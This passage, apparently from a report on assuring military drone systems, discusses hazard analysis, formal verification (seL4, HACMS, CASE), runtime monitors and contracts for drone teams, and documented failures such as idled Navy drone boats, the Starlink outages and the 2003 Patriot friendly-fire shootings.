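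Thomas says his templates for causes make results more consistent and less dependent on the analyst. In his slides he lists 14 uses of them since 2016, including Robertson's and Kopeikin's theses, and says every one found something new. This is limited evidence for the templates, because extra work on a complex system nearly always finds something. To test consistency, separate teams would have to analyse the same system without seeing one another's results. Thomas acknowledges that it is unclear whether the templates make an analysis take longer.

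### No probabilities and no proof of completeness

STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is. Baumgart and colleagues regard this as a practical drawback, because the safety standards for industrial machinery require companies to rate each hazard. The usual rating combines the severity of the harm, the probability of the failure and the chance that people could avoid the accident. A company using STPA would therefore need a second method to meet these standards.

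One reply is that a probability would often be meaningless. Nobody can say how many times per million hours a designer forgets a requirement, and a new drone has no service history from which to calculate failure rates. The aviation experts saw STPA's ability to assess technology without such data as an advantage. But an armed force still has to decide which problems to fix first. Baumgart's team describe an extension called STPA-RAM that uses reliability data and a Petri net simulation to estimate how often losses would occur. This can work for engines and radios, but it cannot provide the probability that an enemy will forge a message next month, so a calculated total would leave out some of the most important risks.

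The remaining objection is that no analyst can prove that the list of hazards is complete. Thomas argues that the templates make some proofs of coverage possible. A controller that gives a dangerous command has received either correct or incorrect information about the situation, so an analyst who examines both cases for every command in the diagram has covered every dangerous command in it. The analyst may still overlook a particular reason for a command, and the proof doesn't cover anything missing from the diagram, such as the tow line that the harbour control structure left out.

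Two teams working separately could estimate how many hazards they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has then found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found about half of all hazards, the total is about 60, because it found 30. Together the teams have found 50, which leaves about ten that neither has found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. The real number missed is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the most obscure hazards.

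## Formal proof, runtime monitors and attack tests

A hazard analysis produces constraints, such as the rule that no message may start a boat's engine during a tow. Engineers then have to check whether the software satisfies them. Testers cannot try every input, but a formal proof covers them all if its assumptions hold.

### What a proof establishes

Suppose a drone must never fly above 120 metres, and a small program checks each requested height. If the request is above 120, the program passes on 120. Otherwise it passes on the request unchanged. Every request falls into one of these two cases, and the output is at most 120 in both, so it never exceeds the limit. If the requests are 64-bit whole numbers, testing every possible one at a rate of a million per second would take almost 600,000 years.

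The proof assumes that the request is an ordinary number. The usual computer format for decimals includes a special value that means "not a number". The test "is this above 120?" always returns "no" for that value, so the program would pass it to the autopilot. The rule may also be wrong. If the real limit is 120 metres above sea level but the program receives height above the ground, the drone can exceed the limit over high ground even though the proof is still valid.

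Proofs about real software have too many cases for a person to check reliably, so people or search programs construct the proof and a computer checks each step. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, with full control of the hardware) that isolates other programs from one another. Gernot Heiser, who leads a research group that develops seL4, reports in *seL4* (2026) that the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of code. Proofs now connect security properties to the kernel's specification, the specification to the code, and the code to the instructions that the processor runs.

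The effort of formal proof grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Engineers therefore prove a small kernel correct and use it to contain larger programs that they cannot prove.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the result depends. The second column below suggests how some of them could fail on a drone.

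| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written processor instructions and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | A mistake there could undermine everything above it |
| The hardware works as its specification states | A chip is faulty, or somebody has tampered with it |
| Devices with direct access to memory do not misuse it | A camera or radio chip overwrites the kernel |
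| Secrets leak only through channels in the model (for the proof of confidentiality) | A hostile program infers a secret from how long an operation takes |

The assumptions behind a formal proof do fail in practice. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers tested C compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the processor, by running them on random programs. They found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. The researchers found no errors in the part that the proof did cover, despite testing it for about six years of processor time.

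### The HACMS vehicles

Between 2012 and 2017, the US military research agency DARPA tried these methods on aircraft and ground vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

A red team had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code. It found serious weaknesses in all of the vehicles and took control of the quadcopter in flight. Engineers then rebuilt much of the software. They proved that the new quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that it would eventually act on any valid message it received, though this second proof does not cover jamming.

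| Stage | What the attackers had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, documents and source code | Serious weaknesses everywhere, and control of the quadcopter in flight |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, phase 1 | The same, for remote attacks only | No break-in |
| Both aircraft, phase 2 | The same, plus full control of one compartment of the mission computer | The camera software in that compartment failed, but the attackers could not get out of it or disturb the flight |
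| Helicopter, phase 3 | A hostile maintenance worker, or a camera that arrived with malicious software | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

The phase 2 result matters most for a system of systems, because the test resembled an attack through a compromised member. The attackers already had access to part of the system, and the damage did not spread beyond that part. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

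Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of the laboratory that led the red team, is more mixed. It credits the vehicles with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack. However, one aircraft violated its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay within, because the specification did not match what its designers wanted. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software poorly modelled how quickly it could slow down. Communications had weaknesses because DARPA had ruled much of the subject out of scope. Some engineers misused the proof tools and believed they had guarantees that the tools did not provide.

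The improvement between the first and last HACMS tests was large, but proofs were only one cause. The engineers also replaced old code, added authentication and divided the software into compartments. HACMS had no comparison vehicle rebuilt with equal care but without proofs, so we don't know how much the proofs contributed.

DARPA later invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON security conference to steal a drone running seL4. Heiser writes that nobody compromised the system. A conference lasts only a few days, so this result adds less evidence than the six-week tests did.

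### From HACMS to drone teams

HACMS relied on specialists, but its successor, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to give ordinary aerospace engineers tools they could use themselves. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the tools examine a model of a design, suggest security requirements and insert components to meet them. In the paper's example, the design of a surveillance drone gained seven requirements. The tools added filters that block malformed messages and monitors for suspicious flight plans, and confined the old mission-planning software to its own compartment.

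Engineers at Collins Aerospace with no experience of formal methods then used the tools to connect wireless tablets to the electronics of a CH-47F helicopter in a laboratory. With help from the researchers, they finished on time and within budget. However, the seL4 proofs did not yet cover the helicopter's processor. The team expected only minor differences from similar processors but had not proved this.

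DARPA's current programme, PROVERS, aims to build proof tools into normal software development so that proofs stay current as the code changes. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that software for a team of drones completed a simulated surveillance mission while part of it ran on seL4 on real hardware. The software needs several processor cores for full performance, and seL4's support for that was unfinished, so two applications ran elsewhere in the laboratory. The simulated flight matched an earlier demonstration. This shows that existing drone software can run on seL4 unchanged, but not how the combination would resist an attack.

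As of March 2026, Heiser wrote, the proofs still applied only to a single core. He expected the version that guarantees each program its share of processor time to be fully verified in 2027. A proof that the kernel prevents leaks through timing is also in progress, and Sison (2026) notes that it will depend on hardware support. The security proofs have been extended to 64-bit Arm processors, a common type in drones, according to abstracts for a September summit (seL4, 2026).

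Language models are reducing the labour of formal proof. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, gave language models the English requirements for an infant incubator's temperature controller. Without guidance, a model could not finish one block of formal requirements in 33 minutes. With rules drawn from verified examples, a model produced more than 40 formal requirements, and in a second experiment repaired the code until the checking tools accepted it, in under 20 minutes. The recorded run with the rules also used a newer model, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

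The checking tools reject code that breaks a formal requirement, but they cannot verify that the requirement matches the intended meaning of the English, so a person still has to read the requirement. The geofence in HACMS failed because its formal requirement did not match that meaning.

The Pentagon is now trying to move these methods into service. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced a project of about 24 months on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, and according to MeriTalk, DARPA is offering to pay for red-team tests before and after such refits. In the Senate's report on the fiscal 2026 defence bill, the Armed Services Committee ordered a strategy for wider use. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, presents a proposal with five levels of evidence that a contractor could deliver:

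1. an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture
2. a description of every valid input at every interface
3. a certificate that the software cannot corrupt its own memory
4. proofs of particular properties that matter to the mission
5. proofs that the software is correct and withstands defined threats

The second level may bring a system of systems the most benefit for the effort, since it gives every maker a precise account of what the others will accept. A drone at the fifth level could still join a force whose interactions nobody has analysed.

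### Contracts between drones

Engineers use contracts to extend proofs from components to a whole system. A contract states what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. The CASE tools check that each component's assumptions follow from what the others guarantee, and that the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole system. Engineers can then prove separately that each component meets its contract, instead of analysing all the software at once.

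Suppose two drones approach each other at a combined 30 metres a second and must stay at least 20 metres apart. Their contract assumes a position update every 0.1 seconds, with a total error of at most 5 metres. The distance can shrink by 3 metres between updates, so the drones may be up to 8 metres closer than last reported. They must therefore start to turn away before the reported distance falls to 28 metres plus the room they need to turn.

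In general, if updates arrive every *T* seconds, the uncertainty is 30*T* + 5 metres.

| Time between updates | Uncertainty | Smallest safe reported distance | True distance that a report of 28 m could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 8 m | 28 m | 20 m |
| 0.5 s | 20 m | 40 m | 8 m |
| 1 s | 35 m | 55 m | The drones may already have collided |

If jamming increases the interval between updates to one second, the guarantee fails even though neither drone is broken. Both makers can show that their software obeys the contract, because the contract does not cover late updates.

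Once the assumption is written down, a checker can look for a component that guarantees it. The collision-avoidance software needs an update every 0.1 seconds, and the radio's maker can guarantee that only when there is no jamming. The engineers can either write "no jamming" into the contract for the whole force, where the commander will see it, or add a second contract for late updates. Starting to turn at 55 metres would cover gaps of up to one second between updates. Slowing to a combined speed of 10 metres a second would reduce the uncertainty for the same gap to 15 metres. Flying at different heights, assigned before take-off, would work without any messages.

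The 5-metre error is an assumption too. False satellite signals that shift one drone's position by 400 metres would break it, even if every update arrived on time.

### Secure parts, insecure whole

Any single flight either meets or breaks the drones' contract to stay 20 metres apart. Secrecy depends on comparing possible flights, because a system keeps a secret if an outsider would see the same things whatever the secret was. Computer scientists call one version of this property noninterference, meaning that secret activity has no effect on what people without clearance can observe.

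McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that systems can each have a security property that the combined system lacks. In a simplified example, a command post and a relay station each send a random number of secret dummy messages every hour to disguise how busy they are. As an error check, each then announces on an unclassified network whether the total number of secret messages it sent and received was odd or even. For either station alone, the random number makes both answers equally likely, so the announcement reveals nothing about what it received.

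Suppose the two stations send these messages to each other, and the command post also receives secret orders from headquarters. Each message between the stations adds one to both counts, but each order adds one only to the command post's count. If the command post sends three messages and the relay station sends two, both count five and announce "odd". If one order also arrives, the command post counts six and announces "even". Anyone who compares the two announcements can tell whether the number of secret orders was odd or even.

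The leak requires messages in both directions. If the relay station sent its messages somewhere else, the random number of messages would affect only the station's own count and would still hide the orders. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when systems are joined without feedback. They also showed how to join systems with feedback while preserving it. McCullough (1990) took another approach in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* and defined a property called restrictiveness, which any combination of systems has if each system has it.

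Networked forces contain many feedback loops, because drones report to ground stations that send them new orders. A proof that each drone's computer prevents leaks between its programs therefore does not establish that forty connected drones keep a secret from an observer. Designers can use one-way links where the mission permits, require a security property that still holds when systems are connected, or analyse the combined system. All three are harder when members join during an operation and their makers have proved different properties.

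### Runtime monitors

Some components are hard to prove correct even on their own. A neural network that steers a drone uses a very large number of learned values rather than readable rules, and nobody can write a complete specification of sensible flying. A runtime monitor avoids the need to prove the network correct. This software checks a system as it operates and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the system is about to cross a limit.

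Suppose a drone with a top speed of 20 metres a second must stay inside a boundary, and a simple backup controller can slow it by 4 metres a second every second. From top speed, the drone needs 50 metres to stop (20² ÷ (2 × 4)). It can travel another 2 metres between checks 0.1 seconds apart, and its position estimate may be off by 5 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup controller before the drone is within 57 metres of the boundary.

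1. The neural network produces a steering command.
2. Before the command reaches the motors, the monitor calculates where the drone could be at the next check, and whether the backup could still stop it inside the boundary from there.
3. If the backup could, the command goes through.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the command and gives control to the backup, which brakes.
5. The network regains control only when the drone is well clear of the boundary, for example 80 metres away. Otherwise control could flip back and forth.

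Engineers now have to prove only that the monitor, the switch and the backup are correct. No mistake by the network can take the drone out of its area, as long as the network cannot tamper with the monitor. HACMS and CASE used seL4 to keep such monitors separate from the software they checked.

The guarantee still depends on the physics in the specification being correct. If a strong tailwind halves the drone's braking, the drone needs 100 metres to stop and could end up 50 metres outside the boundary. The HACMS ground vehicle crashed because of a similar error. The monitor also needs the drone's true position, so false satellite signals can cause errors in it as easily as in the network.

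A runtime monitor can check only what engineers can define and measure, such as distance, speed and whether a permission to fire has expired. It cannot reliably check whether a vehicle in an image is an army truck or an ambulance, because that would require a better classifier than the neural network it is monitoring. It could instead block fire when two different sensors disagree, but both might make the same mistake.

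A safety margin of 57 metres on each side leaves the network only 86 metres of a 200-metre-wide corridor. A commander may be tempted to reduce the margin, but this is safe only if the stopping distance or the error can also be reduced.

### When many monitors act together

Designers usually test a monitor on one drone. Suppose each of forty drones switches to its backup for one minute in every 100 flying hours, and for unrelated reasons. In 1,000 hours of flying together, two or more drones would be on backup at the same time for little more than a minute in total. A jammer that delays every drone's updates could make all forty switch within a second, and ordinary flights would provide almost no evidence of what would happen next.

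The backups may be unsafe together, just as a shared lost-link rule can send a whole force to the same landing strip. Stopping is safer for drones that can hover, but it also halts the mission. One monitor's intervention can also trigger another's. Suppose drones fly in a row 30 metres apart, with monitors that intervene when the gap falls to 28 metres. If one drone swerves 5 metres towards its neighbour, the gap shrinks to 25 metres, and the neighbour's monitor makes that drone swerve towards the next one. An enemy might start this chain with a single intruding drone.

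Monitors on one drone can also conflict. Near the boundary, one monitor may command a turn back while another blocks it because a second drone is close behind. Designers have to decide which monitor has priority, or provide a manoeuvre that satisfies both, such as descending.

The remedy is to treat the backups as a group with its own contract. Engineers should show that the force stays safe when any number of drones switch at once and none can communicate. Assigning each drone its own height would achieve this, but forty drones spaced 10 metres apart need a band of air 390 metres deep, so drones in different areas would probably have to share heights. Engineers should also plan the return to normal, because forty drones resuming their tasks at once can cause a second emergency.

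In an abstract for the seL4 summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes PROVERS tools that generate checks on contracts for a system as well as for its components. A system-level check inside one drone can have access to every message. A monitor for a whole force of forty drones would depend on their radio reports, and jamming could cut those off just when the monitor was most needed.

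### Where proofs and attacks disagree

A proof and a red-team test answer different questions about the same vehicle.

| | Formal proof | Red-team test |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every behaviour in the model | Whatever the team tries in the time it has |
| A wrong specification | Remains hidden | May show up as a successful attack |
| A wrong assumption about hardware or surroundings | Remains hidden | May show up, if the rules of the test allow it |
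| Meaning of a good result | The rule holds if the assumptions do | This team did not succeed |
| After a software update | A computer can recheck it, but people may have to repair the proof | People have to test again |

A formal proof and an attack test can both be correct even when they conflict, as they did over the HACMS geofence. The software obeyed its specification, and the aircraft still went where it should not have. The attack shows that the vehicle is unsafe. The proof still helps locate the fault, because if the code does what the specification requires, the fault must be in the specification or an assumption.

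Attack tests and formal proof can also be used to improve each other. The HACMS engineers used the red team's first findings to decide what to prove, and the red team's own proof tool rediscovered an attack that people had found by hand. The tool searches a model for any behaviour that the specification forbids. If it finds one, it gives testers the steps to try on the real machine.

Agreement between proof and test is weaker evidence when both leave out the same threats. HACMS excluded physical access from both, and much of communications security was out of scope. Those are sensible limits for a research programme, but an enemy will jam expendable drones and probably capture some, and the HACMS results provide little evidence about either threat.

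When an attack team finds no serious flaw, the strength of that evidence depends on the team's skill. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a drone has a serious flaw. If the team would find such a flaw 80 per cent of the time, finding none lowers the chance to 17 per cent. If it would find one 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 41 per cent. A buyer can estimate the team's success rate by planting known flaws before the test, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

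That rate also changes as attackers get better tools. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, writes in another summit abstract that AI analysis of code went from producing junk in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. Six weeks of resistance to a human team in the 2010s is therefore a poor guide to how long the same software would resist an attacker now. Better tools do not weaken a proof, but they make it easier to search for places where its assumptions are false.

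## Accidents and failures in field tests and combat

Proofs and attack tests cover only what people thought to include. Accidents can expose problems that people overlooked, but little information about them is public. Most information about recent failures comes from journalists who saw internal documents or spoke to anonymous officials. The most thorough official inquiries concern two friendly aircraft that American missile batteries shot down in 2003.

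### Drone boats that idled together

In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise. They relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the US defence firm Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to the other vessels taking part. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

These details come from a Wall Street Journal report by Shelby Holliday and colleagues, part of which appears in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's summary of the report, *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. The two figures are consistent if the Navy meant to launch 30 boats and at least 13 stopped.

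Public accounts describe the cause only in outline and do not explain which inputs the boats rejected, or why. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril mentioned "several" boats and a software fault that engineers fixed before testing resumed. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

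Anduril argues that large exercises are the right place for faults to appear because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. This is a good defence if only the whole exercise could have triggered the fault. If one boat in a harbour would have rejected the same inputs, the Navy could have found the problem more cheaply and with fewer vessels at risk.

Idling is a sensible response for one malfunctioning boat, because a boat that is not under power is unlikely to ram anything. But when a dozen boats idle at once, every other vessel has to avoid them, and there may not be enough towboats to collect them before dark. So many boats probably stopped together because they ran the same software. A test of one boat would not have shown the danger to other vessels, which came from the number of idle boats and the traffic around them.

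### A stalled boat in another boat's path

Two months later, the Navy was testing boats from two rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea, off the California coast. A Saronic boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a BlackSea boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact. Based on their appearance, the article identifies the boats as a Saronic Corsair and a BlackSea GARC, the same type as the boat that had capsized its towboat in June.

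The only public explanation comes from Jeans, whose anonymous source blamed human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns, as in the June accident. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. The explanation is plausible but leaves unclear which boat's software failed and who or what was controlling the moving boat, since a GARC can run autonomously or by remote control.

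| Possible reason the moving boat did not turn | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Its sensors did not detect the stalled boat | The sensors, or the software that interprets them |
| The autonomy software ordered a turn, but the order did not reach the steering | The interface between the two makers' software |
| A person was steering and did not see the stalled boat | The operator's display and the exercise's procedures |

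At 30 knots, a boat covers 100 metres in about six and a half seconds. An operator dealing with a stalled boat has little time to notice another one approaching, so the boats need a way to send warnings to each other. A boat that stops unexpectedly could broadcast its position and a command for nearby boats to slow down. That would work only if both makers' boats could process the warning and the fault that stopped the first boat had not also disabled its radio.

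After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The company supplied autonomy software for some of the boats and said it stood behind the product's safety. Jeans did not report that either boat in the collision was running L3Harris software, so the pause is not evidence that the software caused the collision.

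### Jamming in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine depend on satellite navigation and on radio links to their operators, and Russia jams both. Anduril says that early in the war, heavy jamming reduced many drones' effective hit rates to 10 to 15 per cent. Anduril's own Altius and Ghost drones also struggled. According to The Daily Upside, Ukrainian personnel told Reuters that the Ghost had trouble when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

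The company sent engineers to work alongside Ukrainian units and redesigned the Ghost as the Ghost X. The company says the new version met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests. Other makers avoided the radio problem by using optical fibres instead.

Hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent would weaken the argument for cheap mass, because the plain drones in the earlier comparison came out ahead only if more than 16 per cent of them got through. But the hit rate probably exaggerates the effect of jamming, because drones that reached their target and missed, or that the enemy shot down, also lower it. It is also an average, so it does not show how many drones a jammer stopped at any one moment.

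### One satellite network for many drones

Satellite outages are better documented because they have a start and an end. Ukraine's forces use thousands of terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX, to command units and operate some of their drones. They came to rely on Starlink partly because it had resisted Russian jamming and espionage.

Starlink failed worldwide late on 24 July 2025 and stayed down for about two and a half hours. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who wrote that Starlink was down "across the entire front". Crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. No enemy was responsible, and *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) quotes a Starlink vice-president who blamed the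 failure of internal software services that run the core network.

Each unit reduced its own risk by adopting a link that was hard to jam, but because they shared that link, it became a single point of failure for units that had no other connection. A drone crew near Kharkiv and another near Kherson could have different drones, commanders and missions and still lose their video in the same minute.

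Brovdi responded by calling for more varied means of communication. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of a Ukrainian system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, wanted local networks that can work without the internet. Such a network would keep a crew in touch with its commander during an outage, but it would be easier to jam than Starlink if it used ordinary radios.

In August 2025, another global Starlink outage disrupted a US Navy test and left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters investigation in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). A one-knot current would carry a drifting boat nearly two kilometres in an hour. The Navy was developing these boats to operate autonomously, but during the test they could not continue without a connection to their operators.

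In April, a Navy safety report on tests with several boats and flying drones had warned that Starlink struggled with the amount of data needed to control them all. The report also described problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. The Starlink problem would have been hard to find by testing one boat at a time, because each boat might have had a good connection on its own.

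Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. He may be right, because few alternatives have comparable coverage. But occasional outages are much easier to accept if the boats can do something useful and safe during them.

### The February 2026 cut-off

Russian forces also used Starlink, although SpaceX does not sell it in Russia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the terminals arrived through other countries and were registered to front men. By the end of 2025, Russian units were mounting them on drones that could strike targets up to 80 kilometres behind the lines.

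The first countermeasure blocked the signal to any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, according to The Insider, a news outlet. A speed limit cannot distinguish one side's drones from the other's and does not block terminals in trenches. Ukraine therefore set up a list of approved terminals, and its military users registered theirs through DELTA, their battlefield management system. On 5 February 2026, SpaceX cut off the terminals in the area that were not on the list.

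Blocking Russian forces' Starlink terminals had an immediate effect, though its size is uncertain. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russian units had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many directions, according to IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reports more cautiously that Russian forces relied mainly on older equipment for several days, which some sources said had limited their activity. Beskrestnov himself said that by 9 February Russia was delivering large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front.

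Drone units may have had more trouble replacing Starlink. Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted* cites an assessment that the cut-off disrupted Rubikon, a Russian drone organisation that had used Starlink to extend its range. A Ukrainian brigade commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative. This estimate may be consistent with the quick deliveries, because a terminal that works at a command post may not suit a small drone.

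The approved list worked much like the certificate revocation described earlier and had the same drawback. It also disconnected Ukrainian units that had not registered in time. Beskrestnov said few units were affected, but that does not reduce the danger to a unit that loses its link during an attack. A safer procedure would warn each unregistered user before the cut-off and give friendly units a fast way to restore service that an enemy could not use.

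### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A battery combines a radar, launchers and a control station, and is meant to exchange information with its battalion headquarters and, through the wider network, with radar aircraft and warships. To recognise friendly aircraft, the battery sends a coded radio query, which the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder should answer.

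During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mainly defended against ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A second battery later classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody died.

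Several safeguards should have protected the Tornado.

| Safeguard | Why it did not prevent the shooting |
|---|---|
| Automatic classification | The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include the Tornado's flight path |
| IFF transponder | It had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working |
| Information from other units | The battery was working alone because part of its communications equipment was still in transit |
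| The battery crew's judgement | The crew were newly trained and had little time to question the classification |

The criteria were broad because they covered missiles worldwide, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. FlightGlobal reported that communications equipment was missing and the crew was inexperienced. It reported the suspected power failure in another article.

Official investigators gave different weight to the transponder's failure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* describes a US Central Command investigation that attributed the mistake to this failure and found that the battery crew had followed existing procedures. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that no single cause was to blame and listed the transponder among several factors, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004). Aviation Safety Network's *ASN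 Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* adds others, including aircraft routing and the battery's firing doctrine.

The British explanation is more useful to a designer. A failed transponder leaves an aircraft unidentified, but the classification criteria made the Tornado look like a missile, and the rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire on it. Somebody might have corrected the error if the crew had been linked to another radar or to a headquarters that knew the Tornado was returning.

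Poor connections were common even in batteries that had their equipment. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis warships had inadequate links and inadequate means of matching one radar's tracks with another's, although people tended to assume that they did this routinely. A battery could be "very much alone", and even its link to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. The IFF system had also performed poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

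*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) explains why the crews did not catch the errors. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it. The Patriot community encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

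Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendation. He does not mainly blame the operators, who largely did what the Army had trained them to do. The people in Patriot's control station were a weak safeguard because they had neither independent information nor training in when to doubt the software. The commander in the force of four could be in the same position if the only evidence for a target came from the software that proposed it.

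The task force recommended repairing the IFF system, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. It also wanted training to include confusing situations that crews had not been told about beforehand. A heavy missile attack may leave no time for human control, but the Army could keep automatic fire for times when such an attack was likely. The Iraq war involved nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights, so for most of the war the crews had more reason to worry about hitting a friendly aircraft.

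### Patterns across the cases

Many of these failures spread through something several members shared, such as a satellite network, a version of Lattice or a set of classification rules. A second link or program helps only if it fails for different reasons. The Navy's April tests are a warning, because Starlink, the Silvus radios and the Viasat system all caused trouble. An exercise could check for shared dependencies by turning off one shared service without notice, in a safe area, and recording what every vehicle does next. Vehicles that stop together probably depend on something in common.

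The fail-safes often protected one member by moving the danger to another. When a boat idles, its neighbours have to avoid it. Patriot's self-defence rule protected the radar but led to the loss of a friendly aircraft. Stopping can also benefit the enemy. In September 2026, Iran said that it had captured an American underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* (Vincent, 2026) identifies it as an older Anduril model that had stopped working before Iran took it. The reason it stopped is not public. Stopping is only an inconvenience in a test off California, but in the Gulf it can let an enemy take the drone's hardware and stored data.

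The requirements for a fail-safe therefore need to cover the rest of the force as well as the vehicle. If boats idle as a fail-safe, for example, other boats must be able to detect and avoid them without an operator's help, and the force must have enough towboats for the largest number of boats likely to stop together.

Authority was unclear in several ways. Patriot crews had the authority to fire but lacked information held elsewhere in the network. In the May exercise, sailors were responsible for safety at sea but depended on a company's representatives for advice about the software. The most extreme case is Starlink in Ukraine, where a private company controls a service that an army depends on. Sidharth Kaushal, a defence researcher, explains in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that the sea drones Ukraine uses against Russian ships need Starlink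 for steering and for the video operators use to identify targets. Reuters has reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had service switched off earlier in the war while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake territory. Starlink is managerially independent in Maier's terms, so a commander cannot order SpaceX to keep the service on.

In October 2026, the US Navy sent an uncrewed surface vessel out with a carrier strike group for the first time, which makes the question of command more urgent at sea. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* discusses what would happen to such vessels if the Navy lost the ship controlling them. The Navy could name a successor in advance, but each drone would also need a way to detect when command had passed. If command passed too readily, a jammer could cause two ships to try to take command at once.

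### Failure rates and missing successes

Case reports can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it developed, but rarely how often it happens, because that also requires a count of the times nothing went wrong. The Patriot record has unusually good numbers, but the failure rate still depends on what the analyst counts.

| The two Patriot shootings compared with | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 11 engagements by US batteries | 18 per cent |
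| About 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft, supposing 2 million | 1 in a million |

The first rate matters to an officer deciding how far to trust a recommendation to fire, while the second matters more to a pilot. The third shows why an error that is very rare for each observation can still kill people in a large war. It uses an invented total because the task force wrote only that the observations could number in the millions. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate. If they were independent trials under similar conditions, two mistakes would be compatible with a long-run rate of about 2 to 52 per cent.

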